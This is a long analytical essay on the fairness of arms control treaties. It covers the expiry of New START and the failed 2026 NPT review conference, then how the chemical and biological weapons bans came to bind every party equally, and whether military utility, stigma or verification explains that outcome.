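New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. It did not cover shorter-range weapons or warheads in storage. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

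Moscow had offered to observe the main limits for one more year. Washington did not reciprocate, according to BASIC, and US officials argued that a two-country framework no longer fitted strategic realities. According to Kimball, this is the first time since 1972 that the two countries have had no agreed limits on their arsenals, though some limits in the 1970s and 1980s were informal. Both can increase their deployed forces fairly quickly by loading more warheads onto their existing missiles.

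Letting a treaty expire at the end of its term does not by itself breach Article VI. But the expiry meant that the five nuclear-weapon states went to the April 2026 conference in New York without the best evidence they had presented at earlier conferences that they were complying with Article VI.

### The failures of 2015 and 2022

The last review conference to agree on a substantive document took place in May 2010, a month after the signing of New START. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) called the outcome "an incremental success". Iran's nuclear programme was already a crisis by then, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) notes that governments dealt with it mainly outside the conference, while the Security Council was negotiating over Iran.

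In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposal to hold the conference on the Middle East zone that had been due in 2012. In 2022 Russia blocked consensus because the draft referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had seized.

### Five drafts in 2026

The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and begun a larger military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and had not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. On the first day of the conference, the American delegation objected to Iran's nomination for one of its largely ceremonial vice-presidencies.

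The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a 13-page draft on 6 May, unusually early, to leave time for bargaining. It reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 and called on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START that would cover every type of warhead, according to Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026).

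In a second draft, which followed on 13 May, Viet strengthened some passages, adding words such as "urgently" and a reference to the lack of progress in good-faith negotiations. He replaced the call for talks on a successor treaty with a request that Washington and Moscow voluntarily keep to the old limits in the meantime. France and Russia objected to the new emphasis on speed because, in their view, it separated disarmament from the strategic context. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, which describes the exchange, argues in response that Article VI does not make disarmament conditional on that context.

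Viet cut the text by half after the third draft. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, counted 93 operative paragraphs in that draft and 45 in the fourth, which appeared on 21 May and no longer mentioned New START. The fifth and last draft, circulated around midnight before the closing day, was down to eight pages. Rauf compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph, and Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, traced wording changes across all five drafts. The table draws on these accounts.

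| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Negotiate a successor; later, keep to its limits voluntarily | No mention |
| Disarmament talks | Act "urgently" and "at an early date" | "Constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |
| Commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Reaffirmed as valid | Recalled |
| Reducing the risk of war | Agree on measures, including low levels of alert | Explore voluntary measures |
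| Humanitarian consequences | Of "any use" of nuclear weapons | Of "nuclear war" |
| Reports by the five | Questions from other parties in an open session, in every review cycle | Discussion in a "private plenary", in the next cycle only |
| Allies hosting nuclear weapons | Concern about new arrangements | No mention |

United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other passages that were also removed: criticism of the growth of arsenals, support for no-first-use policies, stronger wording on legally binding assurances to non-nuclear-weapon states, and a statement that the indefinite extension of the treaty does not mean indefinite possession of the weapons. That last statement directly addressed the treaty's division between the five nuclear-weapon states and all other parties.

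Disarmament advocates had hoped for much more. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* asked the conference to call for good-faith negotiations by the end of 2026.

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments. The recorded objections suggest slightly less coordination, with different states opposing different passages. The United States disliked the references to New START, which Russia and China could accept. Russia opposed language on keeping human control over nuclear weapons. France opposed any mention of the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, though a bare factual reference survived. The majority clearly prevailed on the test ban treaty, as the final draft kept language telling the nuclear-weapon states to ratify it, despite American opposition.

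### The paragraph on Iran

The first draft gave each side something to object to, because it named Iran over its safeguards obligations and also noted "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian facilities. The second draft condemned attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities in general, without naming Iran as the victim, and supported a diplomatic solution to concerns about Iran's programme. The fourth dropped the support for a diplomatic solution and added that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that the paragraph on Iran was the only one in the final draft in brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed.

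Taken literally, the sentence mostly repeated what Article II already requires of every non-nuclear-weapon state, including Iran while it remains a party. The dispute was over singling Iran out by name, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. Iran also objected that the text no longer mentioned the bombing of facilities that were under IAEA safeguards.

Viet chose not to put the draft forward and make somebody object in public. He told reporters that nobody had blocked consensus because he had never asked for a decision. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft and accused Iran of holding the treaty's members "hostage". The United States then tried to get the paragraphs on the review process adopted as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, and the conference ended without a substantive agreement for the third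 time in a row.

### What sank the 2026 document

*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each of the three failures to a deadlock over a single regional issue and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. The events of the last day support Goodman on the immediate cause. One paragraph remained in brackets, and the reports name no non-nuclear-weapon state that was ready to block the text because it was too weak on disarmament. Six non-nuclear-weapon states, led by Ireland, complained afterwards that they had shown flexibility and the five nuclear-weapon states had not.

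Georgia Cole, in Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), also treats the Iran conflict as the primary cause. But she thinks the conference might have failed over something else without it, and that the five nuclear-weapon states did serious damage by removing even requests for transparency from the document. Kimball similarly attributes the lack of consensus largely to the American demand on Iran, and the emptiness of the document to the five. Rauf goes furthest, calling Iran a "proximate trigger".

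These accounts conflict less than they appear to because they explain different things. The dispute over Iran explains why no document was adopted, while resistance from the five nuclear-weapon states explains why the proposed document would have achieved so little, and perhaps why so few governments fought for it. Elbahtimy, who watched the last day, describes widespread indifference even among the treaty's traditional supporters. Adoption would have given Viet a success to announce but would not have committed any of the five to a negotiation.

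Calling these disputes "regional" also slightly understates the role of the nuclear-weapon states. In 2022 and 2026 the parties argued over force that a nuclear-weapon state had used against a non-nuclear-weapon party, at or near that party's civil nuclear plants. Russia occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant and could also block the text about it, and the United States was in much the same position over Iran's facilities. The consensus rule lets every party block a text, but the five nuclear-weapon states are unusually likely to be involved in the conflicts under discussion.

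Past conferences give Goodman's advice some support. In 2010 the parties kept Iran mostly out of the discussions and reached agreement. Cole points to 1985, when the superpowers cooperated to get a document even though Israel had recently destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. Neither case isolates the cause, though. In 2010 the five nuclear-weapon states had a quieter agenda, but they could also point to the recent New START treaty as progress on disarmament. A 2031 conference that kept regional wars off its agenda might still fail if there were no arms control to report.

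Little had changed by the end of 2026. France was due to take over the chair of the five nuclear-weapon states' discussion forum in September, with risk reduction as its main aim. In late November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still described the parties as divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Preparations for the next review conference begin in 2028.

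## How the chemical and biological bans came to bind every party equally

Governments tried unequal rules for chemical weapons long before the NPT. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany, but not the countries that had defeated it, to make or import poison gas. In 1954 West Germany renounced the production of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on its territory so that it could join the Western European Union, a defence pact, and later NATO. It also accepted on-site inspections, which *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) calls a unique obligation at that time. Germany was in no position to refuse these terms, but diplomats who wanted rules for the whole world had to satisfy states that could.

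### The Geneva Protocol

At a League of Nations arms trade conference in Geneva in May 1925, the United States proposed banning the export of chemical weapons. Many states objected that this would favour countries that already had the weapons or could make them, much the same complaint that critics later made about the NPT. A ban on production would have met the objection, but many countries would not accept that either. The United States then proposed banning only the use of gas in war, and Poland got the ban extended to biological weapons.

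The Geneva Protocol treated its parties equally because it required little of them. They promised not to use the weapons but did not have to destroy any. About 40 states attached reservations. Most of these kept a right to reply in kind to a chemical attack, and some limited the promise to use against other parties, so most governments came to read the Protocol as a ban on first use.

Stockpiling would have been legal without the reservations, since the Protocol bans only use. But a right to retaliate with gas is useless to a state that has none, so the reservations gave governments a respectable reason to keep stocks. In the Second World War, most of the big powers had chemical weapons but did not use them on a significant scale. Bernauer lists mutual deterrence, military doubts about gas and the influence of the Protocol among the common explanations. The major powers went on to build large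 arsenals, including nerve agents far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. When the United States ratified the Protocol in 1975, it too reserved the right to retaliate, but only with chemical weapons.

### Splitting biological from chemical weapons

The Geneva disarmament committee took up chemical and biological weapons together in 1968. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first and submitted a draft treaty in 1969. The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned states opposed separating the two, and the Soviet bloc submitted a draft that banned both. Many states feared that a biological treaty would leave the chemical one unfinished.

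Britain and the United States justified the split by how useful each kind of weapon was. Biological weapons seemed too unpredictable to be much use on a battlefield, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969. A state that secretly kept some would therefore gain little, and its neighbours could feel safe without inspecting it. Chemical weapons had a proven military use, so secret stocks might give a state an advantage and a ban would need inspectors. The Soviet bloc refused intrusive inspections.

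Bernauer is sceptical of this reasoning, because the armed forces also wanted to keep their gas and the verification argument let governments postpone giving it up. Both accounts may be right, since the Soviet refusal was real and both start from the belief that gas was useful. The argument for leaving inspectors out of the biological ban depended on other governments sharing the low opinion of germ weapons, and the Soviet Union's secret programme later showed that at least one did not.

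In March 1971 the Soviet bloc accepted a separate biological treaty, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the text that December. The treaty required parties to destroy their stocks but included no inspections to confirm that they had.

To reassure the states that had opposed separating the biological ban from the chemical one, Article IX of the BWC committed parties to keep negotiating in good faith on a chemical ban. Like Article VI of the NPT, it had no deadline and no court to enforce it, though it described the intended treaty more precisely. Negotiators completed the chemical ban two decades later. The wording of the two articles is too similar to explain much of the difference in their results.

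### Inspection and equality in the chemical talks

The Soviet bloc's 1972 draft of a chemical weapons ban copied the BWC. It provided for consultations and complaints to the Security Council, and most Western countries rejected it because it lacked international inspection. In 1974, Japan suggested that parties start with a partial ban and widen it as inspection methods improved. In talks from 1976 to 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the ban should be comprehensive but did not agree on how to verify it.

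In April 1984 George H. W. Bush, then US vice-president, presented an American draft of the chemical weapons convention that included compulsory inspections at short notice. The inspections applied only to government facilities, partly because the US constitution restricts searches of private property. They would have covered far more sites in a communist country, where the state owned industry. In 1986 the United States extended them to private plants that supplied a government, but the Soviet Union wanted every private plant covered. The 1984 draft also gave control over these inspections to a five-member panel that would include both superpowers, but the finished convention has no such panel.

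Inspection could reduce inequality between states. Without international inspectors, states would have had to rely on satellites and other national intelligence. Only the superpowers had enough of this intelligence, and they might not have shared it. The non-aligned states supported this argument. The Soviet Union accepted the main Western demands on inspection in 1987, which made the question of who would disarm, and when, much more prominent.

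### The 2 per cent reserve

In May 1989, before anyone had formally proposed a two-tier chemical treaty, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva warned of the danger. Kamal (1989), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that developing countries most feared another non-proliferation treaty "creating two classes of states". One class would be "responsible" developed countries with stockpiles, and the other would be "irresponsible" developing countries asked to accept the discrimination.

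In September Bush, by now president, told the UN that the United States would destroy 98 per cent of its chemical weapons in the treaty's first eight years, provided the Soviet Union joined (Bush 1989, *Address to the 44th Session of the United Nations General Assembly*). It would destroy the last 2 per cent within ten years, but only once every country capable of making chemical weapons had signed. Bush also offered to cut more than 80 per cent of the American stockpile before any treaty if the Soviet Union came down to an equal level.

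The reserve was meant to guard against attack by a country that stayed outside the ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%*, Bush said that more than 20 countries had chemical weapons or could make them, while only the two superpowers admitted having any. A state that disarmed completely might therefore face a neighbour or enemy that had not.

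But the condition meant that any capable state could prolong the exemption by refusing to join. Egypt and North Korea have still not signed the CWC, so under the 1989 terms the United States could still be holding its 2 per cent today.

The Soviet reply sounded more generous. Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, said Moscow would eliminate any agreed amount, "even 100%". The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets OK Chemical Arms Cuts* reported that he also opposed destroying everything before the Geneva conference agreed on a global ban. It put the American stockpile at about 30,000 tons and the acknowledged Soviet stockpile at 50,000.

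By June 1990 Moscow had agreed to keep its own reserve of chemical weapons. The two governments agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 metric tons each by the end of 2002, and to 500 tons each by the end of the multilateral convention's eighth year. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1990) commits both to propose a special conference at that point to decide whether enough states had joined the convention to eliminate the remaining stocks.

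Under a statement attached to the agreement, this conference would need a majority of the parties attending to decide to proceed. That majority would have to include every attending state that had publicly declared its chemical weapons before 31 December 1991, signed the convention within 30 days, and joined it within a year of its entry into force. Any such state could therefore have preserved the reserves by voting no.

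This came close to the NPT's structure, with a class of possessors, a cut-off date and a veto. It was milder, though, because the permitted stocks were small and the parties would have had a scheduled vote on ending them. The cut-off date also rewarded openness, since a state could qualify as a possessor by admitting to weapons it had hidden, though not if it had never had any.

| Rule or proposal | What a state with chemical weapons could keep | What would end the exception |
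|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | All of them | No provision |
| Bush's plan, September 1989 | 2 per cent of the American stockpile after eight years | Every state able to make chemical weapons signs |
| US–Soviet agreement, June 1990 | Up to 500 tons each after eight years | A special conference agrees, including every early-joining state that had declared its weapons |
| Bush's offer, May 1991, and the CWC | None after ten years, unless the parties grant an extension | No permanent exception |

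Other delegations disliked the plan, which divided the 39-nation talks because the United States would have kept at least 500 tons while other countries were eliminating their supplies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers to Renounce Use of Chemical Arms* (1991). Kamal had made essentially the same complaint about haves and have-nots against the convention in general before the plan existed. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Wiping the Slate Clean* blamed the reserve for contributing to some 20 months of delay and said Washington had offended other countries by "declaring itself headmaster".

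### Why the United States dropped it

On 13 May 1991 the United States pledged to give up both its chemical weapons reserve and its right to retaliate. In *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Bush (1991) renounced the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", from the day the convention entered into force. He also committed the country unconditionally to destroying all its stocks within ten years of that day, and proposed that every other state do the same.

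In the statement, Bush gave the Gulf War as the reason. Iraq had used gas in the 1980s, and American troops had gone to war in January 1991 expecting it might do so again. Bush argued that as long as these weapons existed, "unscrupulous regimes" would threaten people with them. He did not mention the charge that his earlier plan was unfair.

An unnamed senior official who helped prepare the new policy told the Los Angeles Times that the 2 per cent plan was "widely unpopular" in Geneva and that the war had brought "a new urgency and, we think, a new opportunity" to finish the convention. The newspaper added that the administration expected little progress and wanted a new inducement to get the other delegations to agree.

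The timing suggests that the war triggered the change. Washington had faced the objection for well over a year without changing its policy, then changed it within three months of the ceasefire. Yet the war does not explain why the new policy took this form, since a government frightened by Iraq could reasonably have kept a deterrent. In March the White House (1991) had cited Saddam Hussein's weapons when it tightened export controls, the kind of selective measure Kamal had attacked. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* urged Bush to reverse the May decision, arguing that it left Americans exposed and failed to distinguish responsible countries from likely aggressors.

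If Washington wanted a treaty soon, it had to remove what other delegations would not accept, and the unpopular reserve was an obvious candidate. On the public record, their objections probably explain why Washington gave up the reserve, and the war probably explains the timing. This conclusion relies heavily on one anonymous official, who had an interest in presenting the change as a response to events and as good diplomacy.

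Domestic plans made the concession easier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms*, Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to destroy its ageing gases by 1997, but allowed smaller amounts of newer "binary" weapons, whose two components become lethal only when mixed. The Department of Defense's *Chemical Weapons Demilitarization Concept Plan* found that the existing programme fitted the 1989 offer well.

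There is less evidence that alliance politics led Bush to abandon his proposed reserve. A news chronology printed with Kamal's article records a West German minister telling parliament in December 1988 that American chemical weapons would leave the country by 1992, with no binary replacements in peacetime. Allied opinion had thus limited where the United States could keep such weapons. But this happened before Bush proposed the reserve, so it cannot explain why he abandoned it when he did.

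The United States still wanted leverage over countries that stayed out of the treaty, so Bush proposed replacing the reserve with a rule that parties refuse to trade with those countries in materials for chemical weapons.

Disputes remained after the concession. Four months later the US government's audit office, GAO (1991), listed two obstacles: running challenge inspections and getting every capable state to ratify. It expected some to hold out as long as their neighbours had nuclear weapons. Negotiators finished the text on 7 August 1992, and the White House promised to sign it (Fitzwater, 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A paper submitted to the Conference on Disarmament (1992) called the draft "non-discriminatory" and without precedent.

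India had refused to join the NPT, but it joined the CWC from the start and, in 1997, declared a chemical stockpile it had not previously admitted to. Its ambassador Prabhakar Menon, who chaired the OPCW's Executive Council, told the Stanley Foundation that the convention was the first truly universal and non-discriminatory agreement to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

### How unequal stockpiles came down to zero

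The CWC's drafters had to bring states with tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and states with none to the same position without giving any state an advantage along the way, so they set the timetable in percentages. For the most dangerous weapons, each possessor state had to destroy 1 per cent within three years of the convention's entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten. At the 20 per cent stage, Russia had to destroy about 8,000 of the roughly 40,000 tonnes it declared, and Albania about three of its 16. The largest arsenals therefore had to shrink the most at every stage, and no state had to disarm completely while a rival waited.

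Possessor states had to declare the location and contents of every storage site and open those sites to inspectors. They also paid for the destruction of the weapons and, in general, for its verification.

The final deadline for destroying chemical weapons stockpiles was April 2007, but the parties could extend it by up to five years, and they gave both Russia and the United States until April 2012. The Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) reported that both were already likely to miss that date too. The United States had destroyed 89 per cent of its original stockpile when Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, promised to finish "as quickly as possible", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

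The convention allowed no extension of the destruction deadline beyond 2012. In 2011 the parties voted 101 to one, with Iran opposed, to let states that would miss the deadline finish destroying their stockpiles under closer reporting, without formally declaring them in breach. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, more than sixteen years after the original deadline.

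With that, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that its members had declared. Eight states had declared them: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that the OPCW does not name, widely understood to be South Korea. Russia and the United States had declared more than nine-tenths of the total. The total excludes undeclared weapons, which some parties have hidden or used.

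The lateness shows that powerful states got lenient treatment even under equal rules. A smaller country that missed a deadline by eleven years might have been treated more harshly. But everyone could see how late the two states were and how many tonnes remained, because the treaty, unlike Article VI of the NPT, had set a date and a quantity.

### What remains unequal

Kamal had feared that the developed countries would take more than their share of seats on the Executive Council, either as permanent members or through extra weight for countries with large chemical industries. The developing countries prevented permanent seats, but the extra weight for chemical industry remained. The convention divides 40 of the 41 seats among five regions, and the last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America.

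| Region | Seats | Seats that normally go to the region's largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |

Sixteen of the Council's seats thus depend on industry. The regional shares also favour the West, whose group has about three parties for each seat, while Africa has nearly six. The industry rule can be defended on practical grounds, because inspectors spend much of their time in chemical plants and the countries with those plants bear most of the disruption. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement on the IAEA's board, where 13 of the 35 seats are reserved for nations advanced in nuclear technology. A Council member with a large chemical industry still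 has only one vote, and important decisions need the support of two-thirds of the members.

The parties have argued for longer over technology. Under Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC, they promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Under Article XI, they must also review their export rules and not keep restrictions among themselves that would hamper peaceful trade and are incompatible with the convention. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1992), negotiators handled Article XI in the same working group as measures to attract every state into the treaty, which suggests they saw the two as closely connected.

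The exporting countries in the Australia Group kept their controls anyway. The group had 19 members in December 1988, when they agreed to add a ninth chemical to the list that all of them controlled. Many developing countries argue that these controls contradict Article XI once a buyer has joined the CWC and accepted inspection. The exporters rely on Article I, which, as Zanders points out, also forbids parties to help others make chemical weapons. He adds that the treaty talks had aimed mainly at the stockpiles of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but by 1997 governments worried more about the weapons spreading to new owners.

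Iraq's purchases show why exporters are nervous. In the 1980s a Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum delivered thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, to Iraq, and Britain reportedly sold it the same chemical in 1988 and 1989. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* cites both cases as evidence that industrialised countries enforced their own controls poorly. Thiodiglycol is also used in ordinary products such as inks, so an exporter cannot tell from the order alone what the buyer intends.

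In chemistry, importing states can reasonably argue that accepting OPCW inspection should entitle them to easier access than non-members get. Their case is weaker in biology, because the BWC has no inspectors to reassure sellers. In 2022 the BWC's parties agreed to work towards a mechanism for cooperation under Article X while the working group discussed how to verify compliance. Many non-aligned states want progress on both together, so the deadlock over one has held up the other.

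## Whether weapons are banned for all only when armies can do without them

When Britain and the United States proposed banning biological weapons before chemical ones, they argued that armies had little use for germs. The same reasoning could explain why the chemical and biological bans apply equally to all members while the NPT does not. On this account, a state accepts a total ban only if it has little need for the weapon. By the time the strongest military powers accepted the chemical and biological bans, they could do without those weapons. They could not do without nuclear weapons, so they would join a nuclear treaty only if it let them keep their arsenals.

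How much a state loses by giving up a weapon depends on its alternatives. Military utility means what a weapon adds to a state's ability to win, deter or coerce, beyond what its other weapons provide. A horrifying weapon can have low utility if ordinary shells do the same job. Prestige is a separate benefit, because a weapon can raise a state's standing without helping it fight.

| Purpose | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons |
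|---|---|---|---|
| Winning battles | Slow and unpredictable; explosives work better | Effective against unprotected troops; mostly a hindrance to protected ones | Far more destructive than any alternative, but using them risks nuclear retaliation |
| Deterring attack | Retaliation would come late, with uncertain results | Can deter a gas attack, as conventional or nuclear threats also can | No other weapon threatens such certain destruction |
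| Coercing opponents | Hard to threaten with a weapon the state denies having | Can terrify civilians and poorly equipped forces | Disputed; threats over small stakes are hard to believe |
| Gaining prestige | None while the programme is secret | Little | Widely associated with great-power status |

The nuclear column is the most debatable. The United States lost in Vietnam to an opponent without nuclear weapons, and Israel's undeclared arsenal did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973. Nuclear weapons seem useful mainly for deterring invasion and nuclear attack, but governments value that purpose more than any other. Nothing else deters as well for a state such as Pakistan, whose likely enemy has stronger conventional forces.

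Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* cites Shintaro Ishihara, a Japanese nationalist politician who thought countries without nuclear weapons had an "overwhelmingly weak" diplomatic voice. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT also hold the permanent seats on the Security Council, which strengthens the association between nuclear weapons and prestige, though those seats date from 1945, when only the United States had the bomb.

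### The American review of 1969

The best evidence for the utility argument comes from National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), a secret US review that Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for in the spring of 1969. According to the document summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he also wanted officials to stop saying "CBW" because the term lumped two separate programmes together.

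National Security Council staff summarised the findings that October and concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They were unreliable and hard to control, and they would add little to a war in which both sides were already using nuclear weapons. Retaliation would also take too long, since a government would first have to detect an attack and then wait for its own attack to take effect. Agents meant to sicken people without killing them looked useful only for striking first at an unprepared opponent that could not hit back, by which the staff meant "third world" forces.

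Laird's office and nearly every other agency favoured research for defence only, because they expected a full biological arsenal to do unacceptable political damage with no military advantage to offset it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, disagreed. According to notes prepared for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, the Chiefs might want to keep lethal agents for possible deterrence and milder ones for certain targets. The belief that the armed forces could do without these weapons therefore came mainly from civilian officials.

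The notes, published by the Office of the Historian as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, also show that renunciation looked reversible, which makes a weapon easier to give up. If research continued and the existing factory stayed ready, the United States could quickly start producing agents again.

Officials found more use for chemical weapons, which act quickly enough to affect a battle. According to the review, the Soviet Union had stronger chemical forces in Europe. If it attacked with gas, the United States could respond with gas to make Soviet troops fight in masks and heavy suits too, and the president would have an option short of nuclear war. Opponents answered that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack, and that a nuclear threat might be more believable if the United States had no gas to respond with.

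The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* set out Nixon's decision in November 1969 to renounce all biological warfare but keep chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. His government had considered both weapons in one review. The Geneva Protocol condemned the use of both, and American intelligence knew little about either Soviet programme. The clearest difference was in how useful officials expected each weapon to be, and Nixon kept the one they expected to be more useful. This is unusually strong evidence, partly because officials wrote down their assessments more than two years before the BWC opened for signature.

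Five years later the case for chemical weapons was weaker but still had supporters. A 1974 National Security Council paper put the American stockpile at 22,400 tons, more than the Joint Chiefs had said they needed. But about half was in bulk storage, where troops could not use it quickly, and the stocks in West Germany might not have supported even four to seven divisions for a week. The Chiefs wanted new binary weapons. The State Department preferred to keep the existing stock, and the government's arms control agency saw complete abolition as the ultimate objective.

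All these options assumed a possible war with the Soviet Union in central Europe. That danger had largely gone by May 1991, when Bush gave up both the planned chemical reserve and the right to retaliate. The Warsaw Pact dissolved seven weeks later. The weapons' declining usefulness helps explain why Washington could now make a concession to the other delegations, though not why it did so that month.

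### Gas against protected and unprotected troops

The First World War had already shown how much the value of gas depended on the opponent's protective equipment. The first large German chlorine attack, at Ypres in April 1915, opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. The Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it, and the Allies soon began issuing masks. Later gases that injured the skin were harder to protect against, but they did not restore the advantage of the first surprise attack.

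Historians usually put gas casualties in the First World War at about 1.3 million, including some 90,000 deaths, out of nine or ten million military deaths. Gas caused more than a quarter of American battle casualties, but fewer than one in fifty Americans hospitalized for gas died. Russia, which was slow to equip its soldiers with good masks, suffered more than half of the gas deaths by the usual estimates, though the Russian figures are poor and the proportion is uncertain. Gas injured and exhausted large numbers of men, but it decided no major campaign, and each side could do much the same to the other.

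Gas was more useful to armies when the other side had neither protection nor the means to retaliate. Italy used it against Ethiopian forces in 1935 and 1936. Iraq began using it on a large scale against Iran in 1983, when Iranian troops had little protection, and caused tens of thousands of casualties over the next five years. In March 1988 an Iraqi chemical attack killed several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Iraqi forces also used gas in the offensives that pushed Iran back that spring, and the fear of chemical missiles led more people to flee Tehran.

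Gas was one of several reasons Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer. Iraq also had more tanks and aircraft, and Iran was exhausted after eight years of war. But it would be hard to argue that chemical weapons were militarily useless in that war. Iraq did not use them in 1991 against American-led forces, which had protective equipment and could retaliate overwhelmingly.

A total ban can therefore apply the same rule to every state while requiring some to give up much more than others. The United States gave up an ageing stockpile that it might never have used, while a government fighting poorly equipped neighbours or its own rebels gave up an effective weapon. *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, a history by the political scientist Richard Price, covers the wars in Ethiopia and Iran. Its publisher's description notes that people have condemned chemical weapons as the "poor man's bomb", a complaint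 about their cheapness as well as their cruelty.

### Moral stigma

Price himself explains the chemical ban mainly through moral stigma. In *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo*, excerpted on the history website Bunk, he argues that people condemn most new weapons at first, from the crossbow to the drone, and grudgingly accept them later. Gas did not follow that pattern. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he suggested that people never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas as they did to pictures of bombed cities. The longer armies went without using chemical weapons, the more people believed that nobody should use them.

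After the large gas attack in Syria in August 2013, both the government and the rebels denied responsibility. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo 2*, argued that the denials and the international outcry had reinforced the taboo on chemical weapons. Governments do lie less often about acts they consider respectable, but a government facing American air strikes would deny a gas attack whatever it thought of the morality. Price's theory is also hard to refute if both compliance and denied violations count as support for it.

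Stigma clearly affected American policy. Officials repeatedly mentioned political damage in 1969, and in August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 186 against funding a binary weapons plant. The National Security Council paper from that year concluded that public attitudes, expressed through Congress, would probably prevent the United States from building a significant binary force.

If public hostility stops an army from buying modern chemical weapons, storing them near the front and training with them, those weapons will be less useful in a war. Stigma may therefore have caused some of the low utility that made the ban acceptable, which complicates the utility argument.

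Stigma does not explain everything, though, because Washington gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones, even though the Geneva Protocol condemned both. The nuclear states have also kept their weapons for decades, although Tannenwald lists the belief that using nuclear weapons is bad among the principles with widespread support in the non-proliferation regime. Governments can condemn the use of a weapon and still want it as a deterrent, as most of the big powers did with gas between 1925 and 1993.

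### Whether inspection matters more

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. A state needs to see that its rival is complying, but the inspections that show this may also reveal where the rival is weak. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 even though it had nothing to hide, because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement limited only large warships, which foreign spies could count without inspectors.

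Governments banned biological weapons first, without inspectors, and have still not agreed a nuclear ban that includes the nuclear-armed states. Ease of inspection does not explain this order, because nuclear programmes are easier to inspect. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium through a fairly small number of specialised plants, as the IAEA does in Japan. They would find a hidden germ programme much harder to spot, because an ordinary laboratory or vaccine factory has similar equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that states want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

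Coe and Vaynman's own model suggests how this could happen. Suppose that one state promises not to arm and admits no inspectors. The deal can hold only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W_n-V_p)-k.$$

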